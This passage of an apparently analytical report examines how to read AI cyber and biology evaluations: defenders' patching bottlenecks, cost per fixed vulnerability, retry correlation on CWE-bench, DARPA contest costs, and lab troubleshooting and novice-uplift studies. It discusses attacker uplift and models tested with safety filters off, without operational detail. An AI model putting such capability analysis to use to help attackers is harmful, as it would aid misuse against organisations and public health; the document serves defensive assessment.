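Neither formula accounts for help at one stage making another stage worse. Suppose the maintainer has 40 hours a month, needs one hour to check a report and five to write a patch, and checks every report first. With ten reports a month, she has 30 hours left, enough for six patches. With 30 reports she has time for two, and with 40 she has time for none. If the extra reports come from someone else's better discovery tool, that tool reduces the number of bugs she fixes, unless she limits how many reports she reads.

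### Attack chains, and the missing exercise for defenders

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of tests built at Google DeepMind around attackers' bottlenecks. The researchers started from more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and chose a set of typical attacks. The types they describe are phishing, malware, denial of service, interception of communications, SQL injection (slipping database commands into a website's input) and zero-day attacks, which use a flaw the vendor doesn't know about.

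For each type, they looked for the stages that take human attackers the most time, effort or expert knowledge, or are hardest to scale up. They then designed tests for those stages and proposed combining the results into a score for how much a model reduces these demands on attackers.

Different types of attack have different bottlenecks. In a zero-day attack, they include finding the flaw, writing a reliable exploit and using it before a patch appears. In phishing, they include gathering information about the victim and preparing a convincing message. A score for vulnerability discovery is therefore relevant to zero-day attacks but nearly irrelevant to phishing, although a security team has to worry about both.

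Rodriguez and colleagues wrote 50 new challenges and tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model now far out of date, on them. It solved 40% of the challenges on avoiding detection but only 6.25% of those on exploiting vulnerabilities. An overall average would have hidden this difference. The researchers concluded that other evaluations had concentrated on exploitation and neglected later stages, such as staying unnoticed inside a network.

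They planned to measure how much time and money a model saves compared with people or existing tools, but they mostly report shares of challenges solved, which don't provide a value for s. A combined score could also mislead. If a model makes two stages of an attack take almost no time or money and leaves the slowest one unchanged, the average time and money per stage falls a lot, but the attacker completes no more attacks.

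The framework is meant to help defenders decide where to place their defenses, but it divides the attacker's work into stages, not the defender's. Doing the same for defenders would start with a set of defensive jobs. The table lists four candidates, with a guess at the bottleneck in each. Each organization would have to check these guesses against its own records.

| Job | Result that counts | Likely bottleneck | What to test |
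|---|---|---|---|
| A volunteer maintains a library | A correct fix released | Her hours for checking reports and writing patches | Triage on her usual mix of reports; repair under strict checks |
| A company fixes its own product | A fix its customers can install | Review and testing | How much reviewing time the model saves without letting bad patches through |
| A hospital keeps its systems up to date | The fix on every affected machine | Finding the machines, testing the update, restarting | Whether the model finds every copy and predicts what an update will break |
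| A security team investigates alerts | The intruder removed | Analysts' time per alert | Alerts correctly closed per hour, and intrusions missed |

Readers can learn little about any of the four rows from a score for finding new vulnerabilities. Guo and colleagues did part of this exercise in 2025 by grading AI's effect on each step of attack and defense, from "no demonstrated effect" to large-scale use. They found that AI was advancing automation in threat detection and security monitoring but was not yet widely used for triage and remediation. Their grades describe where people use AI, which may not be where defenders need it most.

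### Where AI could speed up patching

Two studies from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examine the hospital's part of the work. In *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?* (2022), Lohn and Jackson modeled the race between defenders installing patches and attackers exploiting the flaws those patches fix. In their model, a computer counts as exposed while it lacks the patch and attackers have a working exploit.

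The delays come from earlier research. About 80% of vulnerabilities had a patch by the day of disclosure, and 80% of the rest had one within two months. Attackers had exploits for about half of the vulnerabilities within 50 days. Installation was much slower. After 100 days, only about half of all machines had the patch for half of the vulnerabilities.

The researchers then sped up one stage at a time:

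- If vendors wrote every patch instantly, the peak share of exposed computers would fall by about 13%, and exposure on day 100 would fall by about 20%.
- If users installed patches five times faster, the peak would fall by about 25%. Lohn and Jackson give the drop on day 100 as 400%. Nothing can fall by more than 100%, so they probably mean that exposure would otherwise be five times as high.
- If vendors wrote patches instantly and attackers wrote exploits instantly, about 30% more systems would be exposed on day 100 than without either improvement.

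In the last result, which matters most for interpreting a shared skill, defenders end up worse off even though both sides get the greatest possible improvement in writing code. Attackers had been held back by writing exploits, so the improvement helps them more than defenders, whose bottleneck was something other than writing patches.

The inputs are old. The installation figure comes from a 2015 study, and automatic updates have since spread. People who find a flaw often keep it private until the patch is ready, so a patch on the day of disclosure doesn't prove that the vendor wrote it quickly. Lohn and Jackson describe the models as highly uncertain and hope mainly to get people to state their assumptions.

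Installing updates is slow partly because defenders have to keep their systems running, as Lohn (2025) points out in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded airlines in 2024, so administrators have good reason to test updates before installing them. The table lists the causes of delay he discusses and what might reduce each one.

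| Cause of delay | What might shorten it |
|---|---|
| Too few people for a long list of updates | AI that works reliably without constant supervision |
| Uncertainty about what an update will break elsewhere in the network | AI with the skill of a human expert, or better |
| Mistakes in the updates themselves | AI better than human experts, since large vendors already employ experts |
| Systems that can't go offline | Live patching, which changes a program without restarting it |
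| Slow approval | Giving staff authority to act, or AI that answers managers' technical questions |

Models have improved since Lohn wrote this in April 2025, so the top rows may now be within reach. The bottom row depends mostly on the organization. A hospital that requires a committee to approve every restart would still have to wait for that approval, even with a much better model.

Attackers have slow stages too. Lohn argues that a whole campaign remains slow if any part of it does. Intruders sometimes move slowly on purpose to avoid detection, and they would still have that reason with a faster model. Defenders can also add delays, for instance by holding large file transfers until a person approves them. This could cancel part of an attacker's gain, but it would also delay legitimate transfers.

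### Organizations with old systems and few staff

In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), Murphy and Stone argue that only a small minority of companies can put a better tool to use, although much of the debate about attack and defense assumes that the defender can. They call the other companies "trailing-edge organizations", which depend on old software, have too few security staff and are slow to install patches. In a British government survey they cite, only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and 19% had given staff any cybersecurity training in the past year.

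The credit agency Equifax was one such company, and a discovery score would have meant little to it. In March 2017, the developers of Apache Struts, a tool for building web applications, announced a serious vulnerability and a fix. The US government warned Equifax, and the company patched most of its systems within days. It missed one old application because its process relied on employees remembering which software ran where. Attackers broke in through that application in May, went unnoticed for 76 days and stole records on about 148 million Americans.

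Other people had already found the flaw and written the patch. Equifax's bottleneck was knowing what it had installed. Years earlier, an internal audit had recommended a complete inventory and automatic patching tools, but the company hadn't acted on it. A model that searches a network for forgotten software might have prevented the theft, if somebody had been responsible for running it and acting on the results.

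Murphy and Stone say such companies don't suffer more attacks because skilled labor is the attackers' bottleneck. There are far more vulnerable companies than people able to attack them, so nobody gets round to attacking most of these companies. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* (2026) calls this "attacker scarcity" and gives the example of a 50-person software company that is safe from experts only because they have better targets.

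AI could relieve that bottleneck without carrying out whole attacks. Irregular argues that speeding up the steps that used to require a specialist is enough, even if a person still directs the operation. The effect could be larger than the speed-up formula suggests. If an attack costs $5,000 in skilled labor and brings in $3,000 on average from a small company, no criminal who wants a profit will attempt it. If a model cuts the cost to $1,000, attacking such companies becomes profitable.

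Irregular sells security evaluations, so it has a commercial interest in the warning, and it gives no figures for how many more attacks to expect. Murphy and Stone's argument also depends on criminals being able to get capable models without effective safeguards, and on skilled labor being the scarce resource. Some criminals may find it harder to collect money than to break into systems. The WannaCry attack of 2017 spread to hundreds of thousands of computers that lacked a two-month-old patch and caused more than $4 billion in losses, but victims paid only about $250,000 in ransom. If the attackers wanted money, a better exploit would have done little to increase what they collected.

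Still, the comparison between the two sides is plausible for these defenders. A model that can exploit known flaws relieves a shortage of skilled attackers, but that skill doesn't help a company that doesn't know which programs it runs. Such companies also tend to invest in security only after a damaging attack, so they may be late to adopt even a tool that fits their bottleneck.

### Why benchmarks and open-source projects show different bottlenecks

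The evidence on defenders' bottlenecks seems to conflict. On the benchmark *CyberGym-E2E*, the bottleneck is finding bugs. GPT-5.4 fixed almost every bug it found, so perfect patching would have raised its result by only two points, from 65.9% to 67.9%. If it had found a bug in every task and fixed those bugs at the same rate, its result would have risen to about 97%.

Aspen Digital, a program of the Aspen Institute, concludes from Project Glasswing's low patch counts that open-source projects are now limited by validation, maintainers' capacity and the absorption of patches rather than by the discovery of vulnerabilities.

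Both findings can be true because they concern different work. A benchmark run ends when the patch passes automatic tests, which are quick and never have a backlog. Each task also has its own budget, so a patch for one bug doesn't delay the patch for another. In a real project, bugs wait while the same few people check thousands of reports and review and release the patches, stages that the benchmark leaves out.

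The right evidence therefore depends on where a defender's responsibility ends. An auditor who only has to deliver bugs with draft patches does much the same task that the benchmark tests, and should look for a model that finds more bugs. For the maintainer, a model that finds twice as many bugs may be worse than one that halves the time she needs to check a patch. A company that fixes its own code and has enough reviewers could be in either position, and can tell which by checking where in the process its bugs are waiting.

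### Bottlenecks that move

Relieving a bottleneck makes some other stage the slowest. The invented vendor can find 10 bugs a month, triage 25, patch 8 and release fixes for 12. It could improve these stages one after another, and each row of the table keeps the improvements from the rows above.

| Improvement | Find | Triage | Patch | Release | Fixes per month | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
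| None | 10 | 25 | 8 | 12 | 8 | Patching |
| Discovery 10 times faster | 100 | 25 | 8 | 12 | 8 | Patching |
| Patching 5 times faster | 100 | 25 | 40 | 12 | 12 | Release |
| Release 3 times faster | 100 | 25 | 40 | 36 | 25 | Triage |

The discovery tool and its score are the same throughout. The vendor gains nothing when it adopts the tool, but by the last row the tool matters a great deal, because without it the vendor would run out of bugs to fix at ten a month.

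The attacker's gain also changes. Once discovery is ten times faster, the attacker who spent 70% of the effort on it spends 19% (0.07 out of 0.37). Another tenfold improvement would make the whole job only 1.2 times faster, about what the defender gained from the earlier one. This attacker may now gain little from the kind of progress in discovery that helped greatly last year, and much more from progress in writing exploits.

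Something like this may already have happened with browsers. The high cost of exploiting Firefox bugs in Anthropic's early 2026 experiment suggests that writing exploits was the attackers' bottleneck at the time. Scores on exploitation tests have risen a lot since.

Whether a maintainer's backlog is temporary depends on how quickly the finder runs out of bugs. Lohn and Jackson describe the rate of discovery as c/tᵃ, where t is the time spent searching, c sets the starting rate and a sets how fast the rate falls. In their model, the total number of finds has an upper limit if a is greater than 1 and grows without limit otherwise.

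For basic fuzzing, which feeds a program masses of altered inputs until something crashes, a = 3. Of all the bugs such a tool finds after the first week, it finds 99% by week 10, so the maintainer gets a burst of reports and then very few. For groups of human researchers, a is about 0.4. Again excluding the first week, they find about five times as many bugs by week 100 as by week 10, so the maintainer keeps getting reports.

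Lohn and Jackson conclude that faster discovery helps defenders, while more inventive discovery may do more harm than good. The second conclusion is weaker if attackers have an equally inventive model, since they would find the bugs whether or not defenders looked for them. The distinction is still useful for planning, but a benchmark score from runs of one fixed length can't separate faster discovery from more inventive discovery. The maintainer would need to know how many new bugs the model still finds in her library in the tenth week.

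Any claim about whose bottleneck a model relieves should therefore name the actor and the date. The vendor might write, "In November 2026 our developers could patch eight bugs a month and had 60 waiting, so a better discovery score would not have led to more fixes." The vendor should repeat the estimate when it adopts a new tool, when its staff changes, or when bugs start to pile up at a different stage.

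## Converting success rates into coverage and cost per finding

A vendor limited mainly by its ability to find bugs can gain from a model that finds more of them. To judge whether the gain is worth the price, it needs to know how many of its flaws the model would miss and how much each fix would cost. Attackers do a similar calculation but reach a very different answer from the same success rate.

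### One success rate, two results

Suppose a hospital runs 20 programs, each with one serious flaw. For any given flaw, a model has probability p of producing a working break-in for an attacker and the same probability of producing a correct repair for the hospital. Real models have different rates for the two tasks.

The attacker needs only one success. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so

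chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The hospital cares about the share of flaws left, which is 1 − p on average after one attempt at each.

| Success rate p | Attacker gets into at least one program | Flaws the hospital leaves, on average | Chance that the hospital fixes all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 19.8 | Practically zero |
| 10% | 88% | 18 | Practically zero |
| 30% | 99.9% | 14 | Practically zero |
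| 60% | Over 99.9% | 8 | 0.004% |
| 90% | Over 99.9% | 2 | 12% |

In this example, early progress mostly helps the attacker and later progress mostly helps the hospital. A rise in the success rate from 1% to 10% makes the attacker almost five times as likely to get in, while the hospital fixes about two more flaws. A rise from 60% to 90% hardly changes the attacker's chances, but the hospital fixes six more flaws.

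The formula can also work for defenders. Suppose an intruder has to pass through five stages, and the security team has a 30% chance of noticing him at each. The chance that the team notices him at least once is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%.

### Why retries disappoint

Independence is a reasonable first assumption for attempts on 20 different flaws but a bad one for 20 attempts on the same flaw, because models tend to repeat their mistakes.

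In CWE-bench, models had to find and repair flaws without hints, with four attempts per task. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 67.1% of attempts. If the attempts had been independent, it would have solved about 98.8% of the tasks at least once (1 − 0.329⁴). Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues report that it solved 79.2%. The table compares its results on the 250 tasks with those expected from independent attempts, and adds two other models.

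| | Solved in all four attempts | In one to three | In none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, if attempts were independent | 51 | 196 | 3 |
| Opus 5.5, observed | 132 | 66 | 52 |
| GPT-6 Astra, observed | 138 | 44 | 68 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, observed | 92 | 92 | 66 |

On most tasks, Opus 5.5 either succeeded every time or failed every time. Its average of 67.1% therefore combines many tasks it almost always solves with many it almost never solves, and retries help only with the tasks in between. In the extreme case, a model that always solves 60 of 100 tasks and never solves the other 40 still scores 60% after a thousand attempts at each.

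The benefit of retrying also differs between models. GPT-6 Astra is the most consistent of the three, so it gains least from more attempts. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 6.6 points lower than Astra on single attempts but solved slightly more tasks within four attempts (73.6% compared with 72.8%).

An attacker who fails against one program can get around this problem by trying another, whose difficulty doesn't depend on the first one's, while the hospital has to go back to the same program. If all the targets run the same software, though, the attacker's chances are correlated too.

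Scores for repeated attempts also apply only if someone can recognize the successful attempt. CWE-bench uses hidden tests to identify the correct patch. An attacker often has a check that is nearly as good, because he can see whether his exploit worked. The hospital may get four different patches and have no quick way to tell which, if any, is correct. For a defender without a strict automatic check, the single-attempt score is the safer estimate, even if she can afford to run the model four times.

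### What a second model adds

A different model may succeed where the first one always fails. Within four attempts, Opus 5.5 solved 198 of the CWE-bench tasks, Muse Wonder 197 and Gemini 4 Argon 193. All three solved the same 159, and together they solved 226. The other two models therefore solved 28 of the 52 tasks that Opus 5.5 failed to solve.

The three leading models still tend to fail on the same tasks. If their failures were unrelated, only two or three tasks would have gone unsolved by all three, but 24 did. The other eight models in the test solved only four tasks that the leading three had not, bringing the total solved to 230.

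Part of the gain from combining models may come from the extra attempts. Together, the three models had 12 attempts at each task, but Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues didn't give Opus 12 attempts on its own. Combining models also costs much more. Four attempts with Opus cost $7.40 per task, or about $9 for each task solved. Four attempts with each of the three models cost about $33 per task, so the 28 additional solutions cost about $230 each. A bank might pay that to find a flaw in its payment system, but a volunteer would probably do better to run one good model over more of her code.

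### Rediscovery

The share of flaws a defender fixes is only an indirect measure of safety. A fix prevents an attack only if an attacker would otherwise have found and used that flaw. Rediscovery means independently finding a flaw that someone else has already found.

Suppose an attacker identifies 12 flaws in the hospital's software, some of which the hospital has already found and fixed. If the hospital has fixed a third of them, the attacker has eight left to use. If it has fixed 90%, he has about one. The hospital could have fixed the same total number of flaws in both cases.

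Retries help less than expected because repeated runs of a model tend to miss the same flaws. This correlation helps the hospital if the attacker uses the same model, since neither will find the flaws that the model always misses. An attacker with a different model is more likely to find something the hospital overlooked. The hospital therefore has a reason to search with the models that attackers probably use, even if another model scores slightly higher.

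Measuring overlap directly would require knowing what attackers have found. *CyberGym-E2E* offers a rough substitute by checking whether a model's patch also stops the crash that an earlier finder found. GPT-5.4 succeeded on 65.9% of tasks, and its patch also stopped the earlier crash on 22.2% of tasks, or about a third of its successes. For the other models in their own developers' harnesses, this share ranges from 22% to 47%. Removing the cost limit for Claude Opus 4.6 led to many more successes, but the share rose only from 41% to 42%.

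It would be a mistake to read these figures as the chance that an attacker finds the same bug as a defender, for several reasons:

- The earlier finder was OSS-Fuzz, Google's automated bug-finding service. An attacker with a language model would search differently and might overlap more with another language model.
- A defender who kept searching after the one fix that a task requires would probably fix more of the bugs that others find.
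- A single mistake can cause several different crashes, so a patch may stop the recorded crash even though the model had started from another one.
- Each comparison involves one recorded bug. The project may have had many others that an attacker would have preferred.

The figures make it risky to assume that two capable finders will discover the same bugs. Anthropic's case for shorter disclosure deadlines depends on rediscovery becoming more common. If rediscovery is becoming more common, each fix also prevents more attacks than it used to, provided users install it in time.

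### The cost of one fixed vulnerability

The price of running a model is only the first part of what a fix costs. A defender can estimate the rest from five quantities:

- c, the cost of one run, including failed runs and computing time;
- y, the average number of reports per run;
- v, the share of reports that are valid;
- t, the cost of triaging one report;
- m, the cost of repairing one valid flaw, including review, testing and release.

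Each report costs c/y to produce and t to check. Only a share v of the reports are real, so the defender pays (c/y + t)/v for each real flaw. Repairing it adds m:

cost per fixed vulnerability = (c/y + t)/v + m

Suppose a run costs $2 and produces a report half the time, so each report costs $4. Half of the reports are valid, checking one costs $70, and a repair costs $500. Finding and fixing one flaw then costs (4 + 70)/0.5 + 500 = $648. If the model were free, the defender would save $8. If 80% of the reports were valid instead, she would save about $55. If checking took half as long instead, she would save $70.

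### What the AI Cyber Challenge cost

The largest public source of real figures is a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' automated systems spent about 143 hours searching open-source software for 63 planted vulnerabilities without human help. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems found 54 of them (86%) and patched 43 (68%). They also found 18 real vulnerabilities that nobody had planted, and patched 11 of those. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (2026), a later study of the contest, counts 25 real vulnerabilities and 12 patches.

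These are the combined results of seven systems. The winner, Team Atlanta, proved at most 43 vulnerabilities, including any real ones, so a company that ran only the best system would have had less coverage than the headline figure suggests. *SoK* also reports that an ordinary fuzzer, run on the parts of the software known to be vulnerable, found 34 of the 63 flaws. The teams found 22 that the fuzzer missed, which is the better measure of uplift for a defender who already uses fuzzing.

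DARPA gives an average cost of about $152 "per competition task". *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, the results presentation by program manager Carney, defines this as the cost per success, and DARPA's podcast also calls it the cost per successful task. A success could be a proof of a vulnerability, a patch, a correct verdict on someone else's bug report, or a bundle linking such items. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Contest Develops AI Tools to Find and Patch Dangerous IT Flaws* describes the figure as the cost of finding and patching a vulnerability, but a success did not have to include both.

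Carney puts total spending at $359,000. At $152 per success, that implies roughly 2,400 successes, but the *SoK* study counts only 590 submissions after removing duplicates, and some of those are incorrect. The $152 figure is therefore probably based on many repeated proofs of the same flaw. By DARPA's count, the teams patched 54 planted or real vulnerabilities, so total spending was about $6,600 per patched vulnerability.

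That figure is too high for a single defender, because seven teams paid to search the same code. The *SoK* study recorded each team's spending and accuracy, which allows a fairer estimate. The table covers the three prizewinners.

| Team | Total spending | Patches, without duplicates | Valid patches | Spending per valid patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | $103,300 | 37 | 31 | $3,330 |
| Trail of Bits | $39,600 | 24 | 19 | $2,080 |
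| Theori | $31,800 | 63 | 20 | $1,590 |

Even the cheapest of these is more than ten times $152, though newer models may have lowered the cost. Language model fees made up less than a quarter of total spending ($82,000 of the $359,000). Most of the rest went to computing, which an estimate based on model fees alone would leave out.

Theori has the lowest cost per valid patch before counting the cost of review. A maintainer would have had to review 63 Theori patches to find 20 valid ones, compared with 24 Trail of Bits patches to find 19. Trail of Bits becomes cheaper per valid patch once each review costs more than about $260. Some of Theori's rejected patches may have been redundant rather than wrong, because the scoring counted only the smallest set of patches that fixed everything, but a maintainer would still have had to review them.

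### How review changes the ranking of models

*SoK* also measured the work of checking patches. Two simpler patching agents were given proofs of the planted vulnerabilities and three tries each, which came to $341 in model fees. They produced 110 patches that passed the automatic checks. Human reviewers spent two person-weeks on those patches and found 64 correct and 46 wrong.

Assuming a 40-hour person-week and a wage of $100 an hour, the review cost $8,000, or about $73 per patch. Each correct patch cost about $5 for the models and $125 for the reviewers' time. Two reviewers checked each patch independently, which is more than many projects would do, but a maintainer who knows nothing about the patch may need just as long.

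The same estimate applies to CWE-bench, where each run produces at most one patch. If someone reviews every patch and accepts the correct ones, the formula simplifies to (c + t)/p, where p is the share of successful attempts. The table uses the published model fees and success rates with three possible review costs.

| Model | Fee per run | Success rate | Cost per correct patch, free review | $10 per review | $73 per review |
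|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $0.04 | 57.6% | $0.07 | $17.43 | $127 |
| GLM 5.3 | $0.58 | 42.0% | $1.38 | $25.19 | $175 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $1.85 | 67.1% | $2.76 | $17.66 | $112 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $3.87 | 64.2% | $6.03 | $21.60 | $120 |

If review is free, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash costs about a fortieth as much per correct patch as Opus 5.5. Opus becomes cheaper once a review costs more than about $11, which is less than seven minutes of the engineer's time. Adding review costs also moves GPT-6 Astra from last place to second and GLM 5.3 from second place to last. At $73 per review, even a large cut in Astra's fee would barely change its total cost.

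An attacker who can test his exploits automatically is closer to the free-review column. Irregular points out that the expected cost of a compromise falls if each success takes fewer attempts, so a cheap model with a mediocre success rate can be the best buy for him. He would rank models by fee divided by success rate, but he would need figures from an exploitation test because CWE-bench measures repair. Failed attempts also hurt him if they alert a security team.

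The research institute CNAS (2025) warns that the cost of running the most powerful models may keep defenders from using them on all their systems, while attackers can still afford to target one part. At CWE-bench's prices, model fees are not yet much of an obstacle. One run of Opus 5.5 on each of 1,000 code repositories would cost $1,850. If every run produced a patch, reviewing the patches at $73 each would cost $73,000. Longer searches, such as the $168 runs on Zero Energy, cost more, but for ordinary code the cost of people's time is more likely than model fees to cause the problem CNAS describes.

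### Errors that distort the estimates

Every CWE-bench task contains a vulnerability, but a company's repositories may not. Suppose one in ten has such a flaw and each review costs $73. If Opus 5.5 proposes patches only for the flawed repositories, each correct patch costs about $136. If it proposes a patch for every repository, the cost rises to about $1,100. To find out which estimate is closer, the company has to run the model on some code it believes is sound.

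Anthropic's figure of about $2,000 per Firefox exploit correctly includes the hundreds of attempts that failed. If it took 400 attempts to produce the two exploits, each attempt cost about $10. Reporting only the cost of a successful run would then understate the cost per exploit by a factor of 200. A defender should likewise count all her searches, including those that found nothing.

DARPA compares its $152 figure with bug bounties, which it says range from hundreds of dollars to hundreds of thousands. A bounty is what a company pays for an accepted report. It excludes the unpaid hours of researchers who found nothing and the company's own work to triage and repair the bug. It also doesn't measure the harm that a fix prevents, so adding up the awards attached to BountyBench's tasks doesn't give a model's value to defenders. To get a dollar figure, a defender can compare the full cost of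 a fix using the model with the full cost using her present tools, for bugs of similar severity.

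## Reading laboratory troubleshooting scores for legitimate research

The same steps for reading a score apply in the life sciences, but wrong answers waste more time and material there. A programmer can often check a model's suggestion in seconds by running the program, while a biologist may need a week and may use up samples that took a month to prepare.

In biology, the offensive reading concerns misuse, and the defensive reading concerns legitimate research and public health. Both are often based on tests of protocol troubleshooting, which means working out why an experiment failed.

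### Why experiments need troubleshooting

Suppose a plant biologist runs a test that should show a dark band for every leaf sample containing a certain protein, and the picture comes back blank. The leaves may lack the protein, a chemical may have degraded, or she may have skipped a step in the protocol, the written instructions for the experiment. She also ran a control, a sample she knows contains the protein. If the control is blank too, something is wrong with the test itself. She then changes one thing at a time and repeats the test until the control shows its band.

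Much of the knowledge she needs is tacit, meaning people learn it by doing or watching and seldom write it down. In most laboratories an experienced colleague supplies it. Someone who wants to misuse biology may have no such colleague, so risk assessors test whether a model could take the colleague's place. A model that can would also help the plant biologist if nobody nearby has used her method.

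Troubleshooting is therefore a shared skill, but a scientist also needs to recognize false positives. A band that appears only because the sample was contaminated is worse for her than no band, because she may believe the result and publish it.

### What the main tests ask

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the biosecurity organization SecureBio, has 322 questions on practical virology, some with images, and focuses on troubleshooting. It covers methods with dual-use potential but leaves out general molecular biology and overtly hazardous material. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own areas of expertise. A pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% in April 2026, higher than any expert who took the test.

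The experts' low average doesn't mean that virologists usually fail to solve their problems. The questions are supposed to have answers that nobody can find online, so everyday problems are probably underrepresented. Strict scoring can also exaggerate differences in skill. In one of SecureBio's question formats, the model has to select all the correct answers. On a hypothetical question with five statements to accept or reject, someone who judges each statement correctly 74% of the time would get all five right about 22% of the time, if the errors are independent. At 88% per statement, the figure is about 53%. A 14-point gap in accuracy per statement would then look like a 31-point gap in the score.

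The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, a sister test, is more relevant to the plant biologist. It covers methods that a panel of experts considered essential for any molecular biology laboratory. GPT-5.5 scored 56.2%, again higher than every expert. Claude Opus 4, an older model, refused more than half of these questions about ordinary laboratory work. GPT-5.5 refused none, but SecureBio tested it with the developer's biological content filter off.

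#### Tests with a planted mistake

ProtocolQA is part of LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tasks from 2024. Each multiple-choice question gives the model a protocol with an error, and the model has to identify what went wrong. OpenAI also wrote a version without answer choices. In early 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 43.8% on ProtocolQA, below an expert baseline of 54%. Whether models beat experts at troubleshooting therefore depends partly on the test, though GPT-5.3-Codex is also an earlier model than the one that took the VCT.

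*LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) introduced ProtocolQA2, a harder successor to ProtocolQA with 125 tasks. Specialists changed a protocol, sometimes an unpublished one, so that the experiment would clearly fail. They then described the failed result and asked for the error that caused it. The model has to answer in its own words and may name only one error, because models otherwise tend to suggest several changes. The one-error limit suits a bench scientist, who can't try ten changes at once and still learn which one mattered. Across the task types that both benchmarks share, models scored 26 to 46 points lower on LABBench2 than on LAB-Bench.

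*BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) points out that several other tests also plant a mistake for the model to find. This makes them easy to grade, but it guarantees that the written protocol contains an error. But the plant biologist's protocol may be fine and her chemical out of date, or two small problems may have combined. A model that always blamed a written step could do well on these tests and still waste a week of her time.

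*BenchBench-Protocol* instead takes its tasks from real edits that scientists made to published protocols (*K-Bench*, 2026). This brings the mix of problems closer to practice, although scientists sometimes edit a protocol to suit their equipment rather than to correct an error.

#### UK AISI's questions

UK AISI's troubleshooting tests use open-ended questions about common problems in experimental work, and language models grade the answers. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives expert baselines of 44% in biology and 38% in chemistry. A model first beat the experts in mid-2024. By late 2025, every leading model the institute tested beat them, and the best scored almost 90% higher than they did.

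The 90% figure is relative to the 44% baseline, so the best model scored about 84%. It doesn't mean that scientists who used the model rescued 90% more experiments.

A second set of questions includes photographs of things like bacterial colonies or instrument readings, and imitates the way a novice would ask for help. Experts scored between 42% and 64% on its three tasks, and models first beat them in mid-2025. In real work, somebody has to notice that a photograph is worth taking and choose what to photograph, but the test does both for the model.

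| Test | What the model gets | Experts | A leading model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | A practical virology question, sometimes with an image | 22.1% | 52.0% (GPT-5.5) |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | A question about common laboratory methods | All below the model | 56.2% (GPT-5.5) |
| ProtocolQA | A protocol with a planted error | 54% | 43.8% (GPT-5.3-Codex) |
| UK AISI troubleshooting, biology | An open question about a failed experiment | 44% | About 84% |

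All four results support the claim that the models can answer hard troubleshooting questions. The questions are already formulated and include the relevant facts. Laurent and colleagues say that their benchmark leaves out laboratory work, ambiguous goals, and repeated attempts over days or weeks, all of which the plant biologist has to deal with.

### From an answer to a written protocol

The first study of what people do with a model's answers tested written protocols, not laboratory work. UK AISI asked people without a scientific background to write a protocol for a virology procedure, either with a leading model or with the internet alone. The odds of producing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high with the model (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9), which is the figure CSIS cites.

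The institute scores protocols on a 10-point feasibility scale, and a score below 5 means at least one essential component is missing. It also had some protocols carried out in a laboratory to check that the scale was realistic.

Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* restated the result as "almost five times more likely". But odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so multiplying the odds by 4.7 can increase the chance of success by a much smaller factor. The institute reports the ratio without the underlying success rates. The table shows three invented possibilities.

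| Feasible protocols with the internet alone | With 4.7 times the odds | Times as likely |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 4.0 |
| 20% | 54% | 2.7 |
| 50% | 82% | 1.6 |

This is still good evidence for a claim about a task, but the task is writing protocols and the people are non-experts. The plant biologist usually starts with a protocol from a publication or a colleague. UK AISI says that a model writes in seconds what takes an expert several hours, so she might save most of a working day. That is a small saving if she then needs six weeks to get the method to work.

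### Novices at the bench

In the second kind of study, people work in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial so far, which followed 153 people with little or no laboratory experience for eight weeks. Half of them, chosen at random, could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other half could use the internet without AI. The models ran without their safety classifiers because the trial was about the risk of misuse.

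The participants worked alone on five tasks that together represented a longer virology procedure. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no protocols and no instruction in using the equipment. The people who judged their samples didn't know who had used a model.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, which was the main outcome, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

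A difference of one person is very weak evidence. The researchers planned the trial assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group would finish, but the tasks turned out to be much harder. With so few completions, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it doesn't prove that models don't help.

Hong and colleagues pooled results from all five tasks after the trial had ended and estimated that access to a model makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so anything from a moderate harm to a large benefit remains possible. People with models were also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the steps build on each other and someone who gets stuck early counts against the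 group at every later step.

#### Where the models helped

The clearest difference was in growing cells, a basic skill in many laboratories. About 69% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, and the model group succeeded about six days earlier. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance. It was significant among the 128 people who attended almost every session (80% compared with 62.5%), but that was one of several comparisons and could be partly luck.

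The models were less useful for a task that involved choosing the right DNA fragments. They often gave wrong sequences or recommended the wrong materials. Participants with models ordered their materials sooner, but their orders were correct about as often as the other group's.

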